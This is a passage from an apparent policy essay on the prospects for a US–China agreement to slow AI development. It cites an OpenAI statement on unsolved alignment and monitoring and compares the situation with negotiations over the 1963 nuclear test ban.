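Most calls for a slowdown have come from people who fear losing control of much more capable systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This fear has affected companies more than governments. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to share it, they would see less value in winning the race, because the winner could lose control too. So far American leaders have spoken as if losing to China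 were the greater danger, and Chinese leaders have warned about loss of control without offering to slow down.

Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, so the lack of a slowdown agreement is weak evidence that none will come. Kennedy and Khrushchev took about ten months to agree on a test ban after the Cuban crisis. But American and Soviet negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, and both countries could already detect tests above ground, so an agreement was nearly ready when the crisis made the leaders want one. For AI, the two governments haven't yet agreed on what to limit or how to check compliance.
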